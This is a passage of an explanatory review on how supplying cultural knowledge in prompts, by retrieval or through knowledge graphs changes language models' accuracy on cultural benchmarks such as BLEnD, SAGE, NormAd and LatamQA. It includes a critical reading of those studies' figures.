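# How supplying cultural knowledge changes the cross-cultural accuracy of language models of different sizes

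## What does it mean to give a language model cultural knowledge?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Most of its information about the world comes from its training text, which covers some countries in great detail and others hardly at all. Models therefore tend to do well on questions about daily life in the United States and badly on the same questions about Ethiopia or North Korea. One remedy is knowledge injection, which means giving a trained model explicit knowledge, either in its prompt (the text that a user or another program feeds it) or by training it further.

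*BLEND* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) asked a set of models several hundred questions about everyday life in each of 16 countries and regions. When asked for the most famous basketball player in Azerbaijan, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered "Ruslan Cfrov", which is not the name of any famous player.

There are three ways to repair such an answer. The simplest is to write the missing fact into the prompt before the question, in a sentence naming the player whom most Azerbaijanis would name. If nobody can foresee which facts users will need, a program can search a store of texts for passages that resemble the question and put the best few before it in the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. The third way is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on example questions and answers about Azerbaijani sport. This changes the model's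 weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output), so that it gives the right name with nothing extra in the prompt.

### Stored and supplied knowledge

Fine-tuning aims to give a model parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights and available without any supplied text. An explanation or a retrieved passage provides contextual knowledge, which the model reads in the prompt and does not carry into a new conversation. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compare the choice to students sitting an exam, one of whom studied the textbook beforehand while another has it only during the test. They count a fact as parametric knowledge only if the model answers questions about it accurately and consistently and can tell true statements about it from false ones.

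Rare facts do badly by this standard because of how training works. The developer has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each prediction. A fact that appears in thousands of documents produces thousands of adjustments in roughly the same direction, while a fact that appears in three documents produces only three, among billions of others, and may leave no usable trace. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, cite earlier work by Mallen and colleagues for the general pattern that models recall a fact more reliably the more often it occurs in the training text. They add that models tend to invent an answer when they lack the fact instead of declining to answer, as GPT-4 did with its basketball player.

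Everyday cultural facts are also rare because people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. Myung and colleagues give the example of what one finds in a backyard, which is well documented for North America and for few other places. Across the 16 models they tested, short answers were right 79% of the time for the United States and 12% for Ethiopia. Some of that gap comes from language, since the questions about Ethiopia were in Amharic, but gaps remain when the language is the same. GPT-4 scored 32 percentage points lower on North Korea than on South Korea. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, found that every model they tested did better in Spanish on questions about Spain than on questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta with 8 billion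 weights, scored 76% on Spain and 69% on Latin America. The two sets of questions differ, so the Latin American set may simply be harder, though it would be odd if the harder set also just happened to be about the region that the training text probably covers less.

A model can also answer wrongly for reasons other than missing knowledge. Ovadia and colleagues list several, including outdated information and facts lost during later training. The most relevant here is that a model may fail to use a fact it already holds, for instance because the question asks about it in an unfamiliar way. An explanation in the prompt can then raise accuracy even if the weights already contained everything in it. A rise in accuracy therefore does not show whether the model lacked the fact or failed to use it.

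### Four kinds of task

The effect of supplying cultural knowledge depends heavily on what the model still has to work out, and researchers have tested it on quite different tasks.

Some test sets require models to recall everyday facts. These include BLEnD, built by Myung and colleagues, and LatamQA, which Karmim and colleagues drew from Wikipedia articles on Latin American culture. One LatamQA question is about the day of the month on which people in Argentina, Uruguay, Brazil and Paraguay traditionally eat *ñoquis* (the 29th). For questions like this, giving a model the relevant fact is close to giving it the answer.

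In other tests, the model judges behaviour against a norm, a common expectation about how people in a culture behave. In one story from *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024), a dinner guest called Michael eats everything on his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal, and the model has to say whether this was acceptable. According to the test's source, a guest in Egypt should leave a little food as a sign of abundance and appreciation, so the right answer there is no. Rao and colleagues give the model the same story with the country named, with the country and an abstract value such as respect for the host's effort, or with the rule itself. When the prompt includes the rule, the model only has to compare the story with it.

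Interpreting a scenario is harder when the cultural concept goes unnamed. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test built around 210 core concepts, each embedded in a scene such as a film discussion or a food festival. One concept is the Chinese *yuan*, roughly the affinity that brings people together. Spanish has no true equivalent, and *destino* (destiny) doesn't capture the meaning. A model has to work out which concept the scene involves before any knowledge of that concept can help. Two other tests, IndoCulture (Koto, Mahendra and colleagues, 2024) and ArabCulture, from *Commonsense Reasoning in Arab Culture* (Sadallah, Tonga and colleagues, 2025), lie somewhere between recall and interpretation. Each item is a sentence with three possible continuations. One item from North Sumatra describes two co-workers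 whose mothers share a surname, and the correct continuation, based on a rule the item doesn't state, is that they cannot marry.

The last kind of task is open-ended writing, such as advice or stories, which is closest to how people use these systems and the hardest to score. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) presents CultureLens, which puts the same scenario in two forms. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present. In the first form, the model chooses between setting the gift aside and opening it right away. In the second, it gives advice freely, and two other language models check the advice against the documented norm, which is to open gifts later. When the prompt named only the country, Llama 3.1-8B picked the fitting option in 76% of cases but gave fitting advice in 58%. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) also includes story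 generation in its experiments, alongside IndoCulture and ArabCulture.

| Test set | Items | Coverage | Form of answer | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | 52,557 | 16 countries and regions | short answer, or one of four options | near 0%, or 25% |
| LatamQA | 23,499 | 20 Latin American countries | one of four options | 25% |
| NormAd | 2,633 | 75 countries | yes, no or neutral | 33% |
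| IndoCulture | 2,429 | 11 Indonesian provinces | one of three options | 33% |
| ArabCulture | 3,482 | 13 Arab countries | one of three options | 33% |
| SAGE | 4,530 | concepts in Chinese and Spanish | mixed: options, true/false, short answer | no single figure |
| CultureLens | 9,261 | 75 countries | one of two options, or free advice | 50%, or none |

### Measuring the gain

Baseline accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly before anyone supplies knowledge. Two measures of improvement start from it:

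*Points gained = accuracy with knowledge − baseline accuracy*

*Share of errors removed = points gained ÷ (100 − baseline accuracy)*

Poulenard and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 5,848 LatamQA questions. It answered 60.2% correctly on its own and 93.4% with retrieved passages, so retrieval reduced its errors by 83%.

Which model gained more can depend on the measure used. Suppose a small model rises from 40% to 70% and a large one from 80% to 95%. The small model gained more points (30 against 15), but the large one eliminated a larger share of its errors (15 of 20, against 30 of 60). Points are the better measure for someone who wants as many additional right answers as possible. For comparing how well each model uses a supplied text, the share of errors matters more, because the large model could gain at most 20 points. The share becomes unreliable near 100% accuracy,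 though. A rise from 98% to 99% removes half the errors, but it could be noise if the test's answer key contains a few mistakes.

Both measures are also net figures. Supplied text can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and such losses offset some of the corrections. Uptake is the share of questions a model first got wrong that it gets right once the knowledge is supplied, so it excludes these losses. If the small model had corrected 36 of its 60 errors per hundred questions but changed 6 right answers to wrong ones, it would still have gone from 40% to 70%, with an uptake of 60%. Computing uptake requires the results for each question before and after the knowledge is supplied, which an average score does not provide.

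Any accuracy figure also needs a floor. Chance level is the score that blind guessing would earn, which is 1 divided by the number of options. Ovadia and colleagues credit a model with knowledge of a set of questions only if its accuracy exceeds that figure. Half the answers right is worthless with two options and respectable with four. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among *L* options on the rest, then

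*accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ L*

On this assumption, the 60.2% on LatamQA corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers, and the 93.4% to knowing about 91%. The gain is then 44 points instead of 33, because guessing had hidden some of the improvement. The share of errors removed stays at 83%, because the correction multiplies the gain and the original error rate by the same factor. This share is therefore the better measure for comparing tests with different numbers of options. However, models seldom guess blindly. As Poulenard and colleagues point out, a partly relevant passage may let a model rule out the wrong options even if the passage doesn't contain the right one.

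A model can score well above chance without being told which country a question is about. In CultureLens, the three models that Arif and colleagues tested chose the documented behaviour from two options in 70% to 78% of cases when no country was named. A model's default choice often matches what people in a given country do, so a score of 75% may not reflect any knowledge of that country.

Scores at or below chance can also reflect the test format rather than a lack of knowledge. Five models scored exactly 34.3% on the multiple-choice version of ArabCulture, which suggests that each gave the same letter for every question. One was Meta's Llama-3 Instruct, with 70 billion weights. Llama-3.3 Instruct, a later model of the same size, scored 75.4%. When Sadallah and colleagues instead measured which continuation each model found most probable, the two scored 39.1% and 39.9%, so the 41-point gap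 on the multiple-choice version probably overstates the difference in their knowledge of Arab customs. SAGE has a similar problem because Guo and colleagues count a missing answer as wrong. About a fifth of its items are true/false questions, so random guessing on those alone would earn roughly 10%, yet the smallest Llama model scored 4% in Chinese and 3% in Spanish. If an explanation in the prompt also gets such a model to answer in the required form, some of the measured gain comes from the change in form rather than from cultural knowledge.

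### Country as a stand-in for culture

Most of these tests treat a country as a culture. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) reviewed more than 50 papers and found that researchers rarely model culture directly and instead approximate it through countries, languages, values surveys or things like food and ritual. Wu and colleagues, cited in that review, surveyed 105 test sets and found that they mostly cover majority populations, dominant languages and national categories, with much less attention to subcultures and minorities.

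Organising cultural knowledge by country hides a good deal of variation, though the choice is understandable because users can name a country easily and reference works are arranged that way. Indonesia has more than 1,300 recognised ethnic groups, and local annotators recruited by Koto and colleagues marked from 58% of items (West Java) to 90% (South Sulawesi) as specific to their own province. A prompt that begins "In Indonesia, people..." would be false, or at least incomplete, for many of those customs. Customs also cross borders. In ArabCulture, annotators judged 74% of the Egyptian items to be particular to Egypt, but only 6% of the Jordanian items to be particular to Jordan. Grouping countries together can also cause mistakes. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) describes a test whose makers treated quoting films as a trait of Arab culture in general, based on two samples in Egyptian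 Arabic.

People within one country disagree too. For BLEnD, Myung and colleagues collected answers from five people per question, and the most popular answer received 3.2 of the five votes on average. A single correct answer is therefore often just the majority view, and a model that gives a minority answer may still describe some people's lives accurately. The norms in both NormAd and CultureLens come from the Cultural Atlas, which Australian organisations created to inform the public there about other cultures. The Atlas is a reasonable source, because its editors interviewed community members and had experts check the entries, but two of the main tests of cultural norms share its omissions. If a researcher also takes the supplied knowledge from the Atlas, a high score shows agreement with the Atlas and is only indirect evidence of how people in 75 countries behave.

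## How much does accuracy rise when the relevant concept is explained in the prompt?

Explaining the concept in the prompt is the most favourable test of knowledge injection, because someone has already worked out what the model needs to know. In SAGE, a detailed explanation raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o in Chinese from 41% to 91%, while that of Meta's LLaMA3-8B rose only from 10% to 35%. Some of that improvement may have little to do with culture, since the longer prompts changed more than the knowledge available to the model. NormAd's gains are smaller but easier to interpret, because its prompts supply first a country, then an abstract value, and finally the rule itself.

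### How SAGE works

Guo and colleagues built SAGE around concepts that scholars within a culture treat as important, rather than separate facts. Four experts, in fields such as conceptual history and applied linguistics, chose about 210 concepts in each of two languages, Chinese and Spanish. A language model suggested some candidates, but the experts made the final selection and required at least one academic source for each concept. The concepts cover nine dimensions: metaphor, daily life, modernity, aesthetics, ways of thinking, ethics, social order, religion and metaphysics. Some concepts have a direct equivalent in the other language, and some, like *yuan*, have none. Others overlap only partly, like the Chinese *guójiā*, which may correspond to *nación* (nation) or *Estado* (state) in Spanish.

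Each question places a concept, without naming it, in one of 15 settings, such as a wedding, a mourning ritual or a discussion of song lyrics. About 83% of the questions with fixed answers include traps, which are wrong options that reflect common misunderstandings. One such misunderstanding is that a symbol means the same thing everywhere, and another is that a foreign symbol is the equivalent of a familiar one. Multiple-choice questions make up 62.5% of the test and true/false questions 20%. The rest require short written answers, which experts score from 0 to 100.

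The published total of 4,530 items is probably too high. It adds 1,365 original questions to an expanded set of 3,165. The expanded set has exactly 100 more questions than the original set in every dimension and language, which suggests that it already includes the original questions.

Guo and colleagues tested every model with three levels of cultural knowledge in the prompt. At the zero level, the prompt contains only the question. The weak level adds a one-sentence definition of the concept, and the strong level adds a detailed explanation of how cultures differ over it. For *yuan*, the definition would give only the basic meaning, while the explanation would also describe the misunderstandings that arise when people equate it with *destino*.

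One Spanish question, which Guo and colleagues present as a typical error, shows why the extra detail can matter. Every model got it wrong when the prompt supplied no cultural knowledge, apparently because the scene invites a stereotyped reading. The one-sentence definition did not help any of them. They answered correctly only once the prompt explained what the concept meant in that scene. Such an explanation largely applies the concept to the situation for the model, which a definition does not do.

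This question is not very typical for the strongest models, though. GPT-4o's Spanish average rose from 40% to 75% with the definition alone, and the detailed explanation added only 6 more points. So questions that GPT-4o could answer with the explanation but not with the definition must have been fairly uncommon, unless the explanation also led it to get many questions wrong that it had answered correctly with the definition.

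### Gains for seven models

The table gives the Chinese averages in percent. The Qwen models come from Alibaba and DeepSeek-R1 comes from DeepSeek, both Chinese companies.

| Model | Nothing | Definition | Explanation | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2.5-7B | 4 | 23 | 31 | 27 | 28% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 10 | 38 | 35 | 25 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11 | 48 | 75 | 64 | 72% |
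| Qwen3-14B | 23 | 55 | 89 | 66 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 49 | 85 | 45 | 75% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38 | 82 | 89 | 51 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 85 | 91 | 50 | 85% |

When the concept was explained, Qwen2.5-14B gained 14 more points than GPT-4o, but it had started 30 points lower and still made more than twice as many errors afterward. The explanation removed 72% to 86% of errors in five models, but only 28% in the two Llama models.

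The amount of explanation needed also varied by model. A one-sentence definition produced 44 of GPT-4o's 50 points of improvement and 44 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 51. For DeepSeek-R1, the definition produced only 9 of the 45 points, and the detailed explanation produced the other 36. The two Qwen models fell in between. The GPT models may already have contained much of the relevant knowledge, so that the prompt mainly had to identify which concept the scene involved. If so, the baseline score is a poor guide to a model's knowledge of the concepts, because DeepSeek-R1's baseline was about as high as theirs.

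All seven models gained more in Chinese than in Spanish. Baseline accuracy averaged 24% in both languages, and the detailed explanation raised it to 71% in Chinese and 60% in Spanish. Guo and colleagues state the opposite in their text and conclude that explicit guidance helps most where a model's grounding in a language or culture is weak, but their figures do not support that conclusion. GPT-4o, which is not from a Chinese company, also gained more in Chinese (50 points) than in Spanish (41 points). The Chinese explanations may have been clearer or closer to the answers.

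Accuracy rose the most on average for questions about religion, by 54 points in Chinese and 45 in Spanish. It rose the least for ethics and aesthetics, by 42 points each in Chinese and 27 to 28 in Spanish. Guo and colleagues argue that abstract dimensions benefit more than concrete ones. The result for religion fits that claim but the result for ethics doesn't, and in Chinese, accuracy rose slightly more for daily life (50 points) than for metaphysics (48). With about 160 to 220 questions per dimension in each language, differences of a few points may be noise.

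### Reasons to doubt the size of the gains

Other models besides the smallest Llama also have suspiciously low baselines. If the multiple-choice questions have four options each, a model that guessed on every fixed-answer question and earned nothing for the written ones would score about 26%. Four of the seven Chinese baselines are below that. The traps could explain some of the low scores, because a model that falls for them will do worse than one that guesses at random. The other possible cause is missing answers, which count as errors. Guo and colleagues do not report how many answers were missing, so it is impossible to separate the two effects.

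The distinction affects how models compare. If Qwen2.5-14B had guessed whenever it had no answer, it might have started at about 26% instead of 11%. Its gain would then have been 49 points, almost the same as GPT-4o's.

The baselines of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B are also oddly similar. They range from 4% to 26% depending on the dimension and language, yet the two models score within 2 points of each other in all 18 combinations. Shared knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the models come from different companies and were trained on different data. Perhaps both defaulted to the same answer, so their scores depended on how often that answer was correct. The table may also contain an error. Either way, these baselines are probably a poor measure of what the two models knew.

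LLaMA3-8B was also unusual in doing slightly worse with the detailed explanation than with the definition. Its accuracy fell from 38% to 35% in Chinese and from 32% to 31% in Spanish. The biggest drop was in Chinese aesthetics, from 40% to 31%. The overall differences are too small to show that the longer text was harmful, but it clearly didn't help.

The study's text and tables disagree elsewhere too. GPT-4o's Spanish average with the detailed explanation is 86% in the text but 81% in the main results table. For Chinese ethics questions the two figures are 94% and 86%, and the text lists ethics among GPT-4o's largest improvements, while the table shows it as the smallest in Chinese. The table also labels the multiplier beside each score as an improvement, but it is the baseline divided by the new score, so a smaller multiplier means a larger gain. GPT-4o's ×0.45 in Chinese means its score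 more than doubled. The study also names a model LLaMA2.5-7B, which Meta never released. This may be the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. These problems don't cast doubt on a rise of 50 points, but they are a good reason not to rely much on differences of 5 points.

A more basic problem is the lack of a control text. The detailed explanation makes the prompt longer, tells the model which concept is relevant, describes that concept, and may come close to giving the answer. Any of these could raise the score, and the three levels of injection change them together. An irrelevant passage of the same length would have shown how much a longer prompt raises the score by itself, for instance by getting a model to answer in the required form. A prompt that named the concept without defining it would have shown how much of the gain came from identifying the topic. The second comparison would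 be especially useful for the GPT models, which gained so much from one sentence.

The study can't isolate the effect of size either, because it doesn't test any model family in two sizes. The smallest models are both Llamas, the 14-billion-weight models are both Qwens, and OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two. Qwen2.5-14B has less than twice as many weights as LLaMA3-8B but gained 39 more points in Chinese and 28 more in Spanish. Differences in training could easily explain that gap. Models of similar size seem to differ in what they know about cultures. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) makes this assumption when it combines seven models of 7 to 9 billion weights, with different training data and language coverage, to judge the stories in NormAd.

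### From a country's name to the exact rule

NormAd requires simpler judgements than SAGE. Rao and colleagues built it by using GPT-4 to turn the Cultural Atlas's etiquette norms into short stories with no place names. The behaviour follows the norm in about a third of the stories and breaks it in another third. In the rest, the neutral stories, the behaviour is unrelated to the supplied rule, and the right answer is "neither".

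The next table shows accuracy in percent as the prompt becomes more specific. For the first column, Rao and colleagues report the average share of "yes", "no" and neutral stories that a model judged correctly. This is close to accuracy because the three kinds are almost equally common. Mistral-7B comes from the French company Mistral, and OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

| Model | No context | Country | Country and value | Rule |
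|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 46 | 49 | 42 | 48 |
| Llama-2 13B | 50 | 53 | 34 | 71 |
| Llama-2 70B | 52 | 31 | 47 | 71 |
| OLMo-7B | 44 | 48 | 57 | 75 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 | 56 | 59 | 82 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 51 | 62 | 88 |

For five of the six models, the country's name raised accuracy by only 3 to 8 points. Either these models had learned little about the country's etiquette or they failed to apply what they had learned. Llama-2 70B instead dropped from 52% to 31%. It probably answered "neither" for nearly every story, since 31% of the stories are neutral. The prompt instructed models not to make inferences beyond the context provided, and a model that followed this literally would have had little basis for any other answer when the context was just a country's name. Rao and colleagues similarly suggest that the country alone gave the model too little information.

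Because of this drop, the rule's measured benefit depends on the baseline. The rule raised Llama-2 70B's accuracy by 40 points compared with the country prompt and by 19 points compared with no context. The lower figure is the better estimate of what the rule contributed.

Including the abstract value raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others. Compared with prompts that gave only the country, GPT-4 gained 11 points and Llama-2 13B lost 19. A value often doesn't settle the question. Respect for the host's effort, for instance, doesn't determine whether Michael should have cleared his plate, so a correct answer still requires knowledge of the local custom. In another story, Emily passes the salt with her left hand. GPT-3.5 called this acceptable when the prompt mentioned only respect and attentiveness to dining etiquette, but answered correctly when the prompt said that people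 should pass things with the right hand.

Comparing the value with the rule also partly makes up for SAGE's missing control. Both are about a sentence long and on the right topic, but GPT-4 scored 62% with the value and 88% with the rule, and Mistral-7B scored 59% and 82%. Prompt length can't explain these rises of more than 20 points, so the models were using the rule's content.

However, a clear rule did not guarantee a correct answer, because a model could fail to apply it. In one of GPT-3.5's mistakes, the rule was to give an odd number of flowers but never 13. Anna brings 11 roses, and GPT-3.5 labelled this unacceptable. Rao and colleagues found that models did worst on stories about gifts, where the rules tend to involve exact numbers, colours and ways of presenting the gift.

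Size made some difference within the Llama-2 family. The 7-billion-weight model barely benefited from the rule, the 13-billion-weight model gained 21 points, and the 70-billion-weight model did no better than the 13-billion one. Mistral-7B beat all three. Training after the initial text-prediction stage also seems to matter. Rao and colleagues found that, with the rule supplied, a 30-billion-weight Llama-1 model judged 39% of stories correctly (averaged over the three kinds) after ordinary fine-tuning and 63% after further training with KTO, a method that uses ratings of good and bad answers. Both versions were the same size, so the additional training must have changed how well the model used the rule.

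Most of the errors that remained came from neutral stories. With the rule in the prompt, five of the best models averaged 94% on stories that followed it and 85% on stories that broke it, but only 42% on neutral ones. At those rates, neutral stories account for about 70% of the remaining errors. The exact rule was no more useful here than the abstract value, with which the same models averaged 45%. They often treated the supplied rule as relevant when it wasn't, which is a serious weakness for any system that adds cultural information automatically and sometimes picks the wrong piece. (CultureLens tests the related problem of rules that are false.)

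People found the task much easier. Two graduate students who were given the rule judged 480 stories and reached 95.6% accuracy overall and 98% on the neutral stories. Students from India, China and South Korea who were given only the country and the value scored 91.6% on stories about their own countries, though that test covered just 12 stories per country. These students had grown up with the customs, so their score is better evidence of local knowledge than of reasoning.

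GPT-4's 88% may be slightly too high, because GPT-4 also wrote the stories and checked them for consistency. The answer key is also imperfect. When crowd workers reviewed a sample of 300 stories together with the rules, their majority verdict matched the key in 87% of cases. The students' higher score suggests that careful readers can match it more often, but some of the small gap between GPT-4 and the students may be due to disputable answers rather than a failure to use the rule.

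## How well does retrieval work for cultural questions?

In SAGE and NormAd, a person had already chosen the text needed for each question. A retrieval system has to find that text itself, and its store may not contain it. Gains from retrieval range from nothing to more than 30 points, and most of this variation seems to depend on whether the store contains the answer.

*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google, compared a purpose-built knowledge base with web search.

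### From the question to the answer

One BLEnD question asks for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, with the options "coffee", LG Twins, Persepolis and Real Madrid. The right answer is "coffee", meaning the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash picked Real Madrid when it had only the question, probably because that club appears often in training text.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues built a knowledge base of about 468,000 short texts for such questions. Half are summaries of Wikipedia articles, and most of the rest only link a dish, landmark or art form to a country. Another 23,000 describe everyday practices mentioned on TikTok and Reddit, and about 7,000 are labelled as stereotypes.

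The system first turns the prompt into a search query. For BLEnD, it drops the instructions about answer format and keeps the question, with or without the four options. For NormAd, the query is the whole story with the country's name in front.

An embedding model then converts the query into a vector, a long list of numbers, as it has already done for every stored text. The model gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so a question about a popular team should get a vector close to that of a passage about Ethiopian football, even if the two share few words.

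The third step ranks the stored texts by how close their vectors are to the query's. A common measure is cosine similarity:

*similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)*

Here *q* and *d* are the vectors of the query and the stored text. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The system always keeps the five highest-ranked texts, even if none of them is useful, because ranking only compares the texts with one another.

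An optional relevance check deals with this. The language model that will answer the question first judges whether each of the five texts is relevant and useful. For the Ethiopia question, only one text passed, and it was about sport in Ethiopia in general.

Finally, the system adds the remaining texts to the prompt and tells the model to rely on its own knowledge if they don't help. Some versions of the system answered the Ethiopia question correctly, although none of the retrieved texts mentioned the correct answer, Ethiopian Coffee. The other three options are teams from South Korea, Iran and Spain, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that the general passage helped the model rule out foreign teams.

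With web search, a Google service writes the query, searches the web and passes relevant text from the results to Gemini. Gemini also gave the right answer this way. The service worked only with Gemini, so the other two models in the study, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B, used only the knowledge base.

### A knowledge base against web search

On all the questions about Ethiopia, Gemini scored 60.3% without retrieval, 62.9% with the best knowledge-base setting and 74.2% with web search. Web search reduced its errors by 35%, compared with 7% for the knowledge base.

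The average gain across the ten countries tested must have been much smaller than the 14 points for Ethiopia. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compared Gemini's results with and without web search on each question, which gave a *t* statistic of 6.49. In a test of this kind,

*t = average gain × √n ÷ s*

where *n* is the number of questions and *s* is the standard deviation of the change per question. Each answer can go from wrong to right (+1), go from right to wrong (−1) or stay as it was (0), so *s* cannot exceed 1. With about 34,000 questions, the average gain was therefore at most 3.5 points. If web search changed the outcome on one question in five, it was about 1.6 points. A gain of that size is too consistent to be chance, but few users would notice it outside countries like Ethiopia.

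The knowledge base did worse, averaging 80.5% across the three models in its best setting, which was not significantly better than no retrieval (p = 0.09). GPT-4o mini did best when it received all five texts without a relevance check, slightly outscoring Gemini with web search. OLMo did no better with its best retrieval setting than without retrieval. The relevance check raised accuracy on average, but since GPT-4o mini did best without it, the benefit must have gone mainly to the other two models.

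Poor coverage was one reason for the weak results. About 42% of the knowledge base is names of dishes, landmarks and art forms from eight countries, and only one of those countries, the United States, is among the ten in the test. The United States, the country models already knew best, also accounts for 19% of the Wikipedia summaries and 25% of the practices from social media.

The other main problem was partial matches. For NormAd's stories, the system often retrieved a text about the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse. A single vector represents both the place and the behaviour, so a text that closely matches one can outrank a text that loosely matches both. The relevance check was of limited help.

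Adding the answer options to the query can cause a similar mismatch. For example, a query that includes "Real Madrid" tends to retrieve texts about Spanish football. On BLEnD, including the options lowered accuracy when the model received all five texts, but raised it slightly when the relevance check could remove irrelevant ones.

Web search also gave Gemini its best results on NormAd. Calculated as before, Gemini gained at most 14 points when the prompt named only the country and at most 7 when the prompt also gave a value. GPT-4o mini did best with checked texts from the knowledge base when the prompt named only the country, and with no retrieval when the prompt also gave a value.

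BLEnD has been public since 2024, so there is a small risk that the web searches returned the test's own answers. Gemini still got a quarter of the Ethiopian questions wrong, so this can't have happened very often.

### Stereotypes and stories

Web search sharply lowered accuracy on a third test, which checks whether a model will guess someone's nationality from a stereotype. A typical question describes a person as "a fighter" and asks whether they are Albanian, Afghan, Filipino or Guyanese. The only correct answer is a question mark, meaning "unsure".

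Gemini without retrieval did better on this test than any other combination of model and method. With web search, it chose the stereotyped nationality much more often. The difference across roughly 4,600 questions gave a *t* statistic of 63, so the share of correct answers must have fallen by at least 46 percentage points.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that web pages reinforce the idea that stereotypes are facts. The knowledge base also contained thousands of stereotypes, from the same research project as the test, but in its best setting it made the three models slightly better on average at avoiding stereotypes. Each of those entries begins with "One stereotype of", which may have served as a warning. Web search may also have made Gemini less likely to answer "unsure" to any kind of question. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because "unsure" is the right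 answer to every question.

Retrieval made no measurable difference in open-ended writing. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues turned ten questions from BLEnD and NormAd into requests for stories, such as one about someone who brings a suitable gift to a friend's house. For each story and each of ten countries, Gemini wrote three versions without retrieval, three with the knowledge base and three with web search. Nine people from each country then rated how culturally informed the stories about their own country were, from 0 to 4, without knowing which method produced which story.

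Ratings of the three methods did not differ significantly (F = 0.18, p = 0.827). An F value below 1 means that the methods differed less than expected from random variation. No method did significantly better in particular countries either. With 90 raters and 2,700 ratings, the study had a 99.8% chance of detecting an effect usually classed as between small and medium, so it could have missed a small improvement but probably not a moderate one.

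With web search, Gemini sometimes wrote a summary of the topic instead of a story. Raters marked these summaries down, which lowered the average score for web search, so some web-based stories may have been better than the average indicates.

The published examples do show more local detail with retrieval. In a story about a family meal in Mexico, the version without retrieval mentions *mole poblano* and little else that is specific, while the version with web retrieval adds *pan dulce*, *enchiladas verdes* and *pozole*. But the prompt asked for a story in which guests of different ages behave acceptably, and the web version includes only children who are respectful and listen to their elders, which could describe a polite family anywhere. Retrieval added the names of dishes, which are easy to find by searching, but hardly anything about manners.

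### Text and graphs in LatamQA

Retrieval did far better on LatamQA, where Poulenard and colleagues tested it with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They split the 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles the questions were based on into overlapping passages of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and added the five best-matching passages to each prompt.

They also tried a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of two things and the relation between them, such as (*ñoquis*, eaten on, the 29th). A language model extracted the triples from the same articles, producing a graph with about 135,000 relations. Triples take up less space than passages and are easier to check and update, but the graph leaves out any information the model failed to extract.

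| What the model receives | Accuracy | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.2% | – |
| The most similar triples, as text | 75.6% | 39% |
| Part of the graph, with a trained encoder | 89.7% | 74% |
| The same, with a graph tailored to the test | 91.4% | 78% |
| Passages of text | 93.4% | 83% |

The second row uses the same ranking by similarity as ordinary retrieval. The third uses a method called G-Retriever, which selects a connected piece of the graph. It scores each thing and relation by its similarity to the question, then looks for the connected piece with the highest total score after subtracting a penalty for each connection. A small network, the encoder, condenses that piece into a vector, which the system places at the start of the prompt alongside the triples.

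The connections in the graph seem to have contributed little. When Poulenard and colleagues replaced the encoder with a simple average of the vectors in the selected piece of the graph, followed by one trained layer, accuracy was almost unchanged at 89.5%. When they removed the trained part and supplied the selected triples only as text, accuracy fell to 73.1%, below the score for triples chosen by similarity alone. Each LatamQA question depends on a single fact, so following a chain of relations has no benefit.

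G-Retriever's trained part also complicates the comparison with text. Poulenard and colleagues trained it on LatamQA questions (though not the ones used to score it), while the text system had no training. Some of G-Retriever's gain may therefore come from practice with the test's format. G-Retriever still scored lower overall than the text system.

The graph beat text only on food, 93.0% to 87.4%, perhaps because articles about dishes share so many words that the search returns the wrong ones. Text's overall lead may be about 3 points rather than the 4 in the table, because its scores for the eight subject areas average 92.5% when weighted by the number of questions.

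The graph's main advantage was shorter prompts, which averaged 875 tokens against 2,814 for text. However, building the graph cost about €72, and training the encoder took nearly three hours in each of five rounds. The graph also worked in Portuguese without further training. On 397 questions about literature, the model scored 53.4% on its own, 91.2% with the graph and 93.2% with text.

All of these results come from unusually favourable conditions. The source article for each question is always in the store. The system searches only the right subject area, so a question about a dance never retrieves articles about films. The query also includes all four answer options, which help the search find the source article because they come from it.

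Retrieval can correct a wrong answer by supplying the missing fact only if the store contains the fact, the search ranks it near the top, and the model uses it. If each step works 80% of the time, retrieval corrects only about half of the errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). LatamQA guarantees the first step and makes the second much easier, but real systems have no such guarantees. The 33-point gain is good evidence that a small model can use a relevant passage, but weak evidence of how often a search would find one for a question nobody had prepared for.

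### Small models with retrieval, large models without

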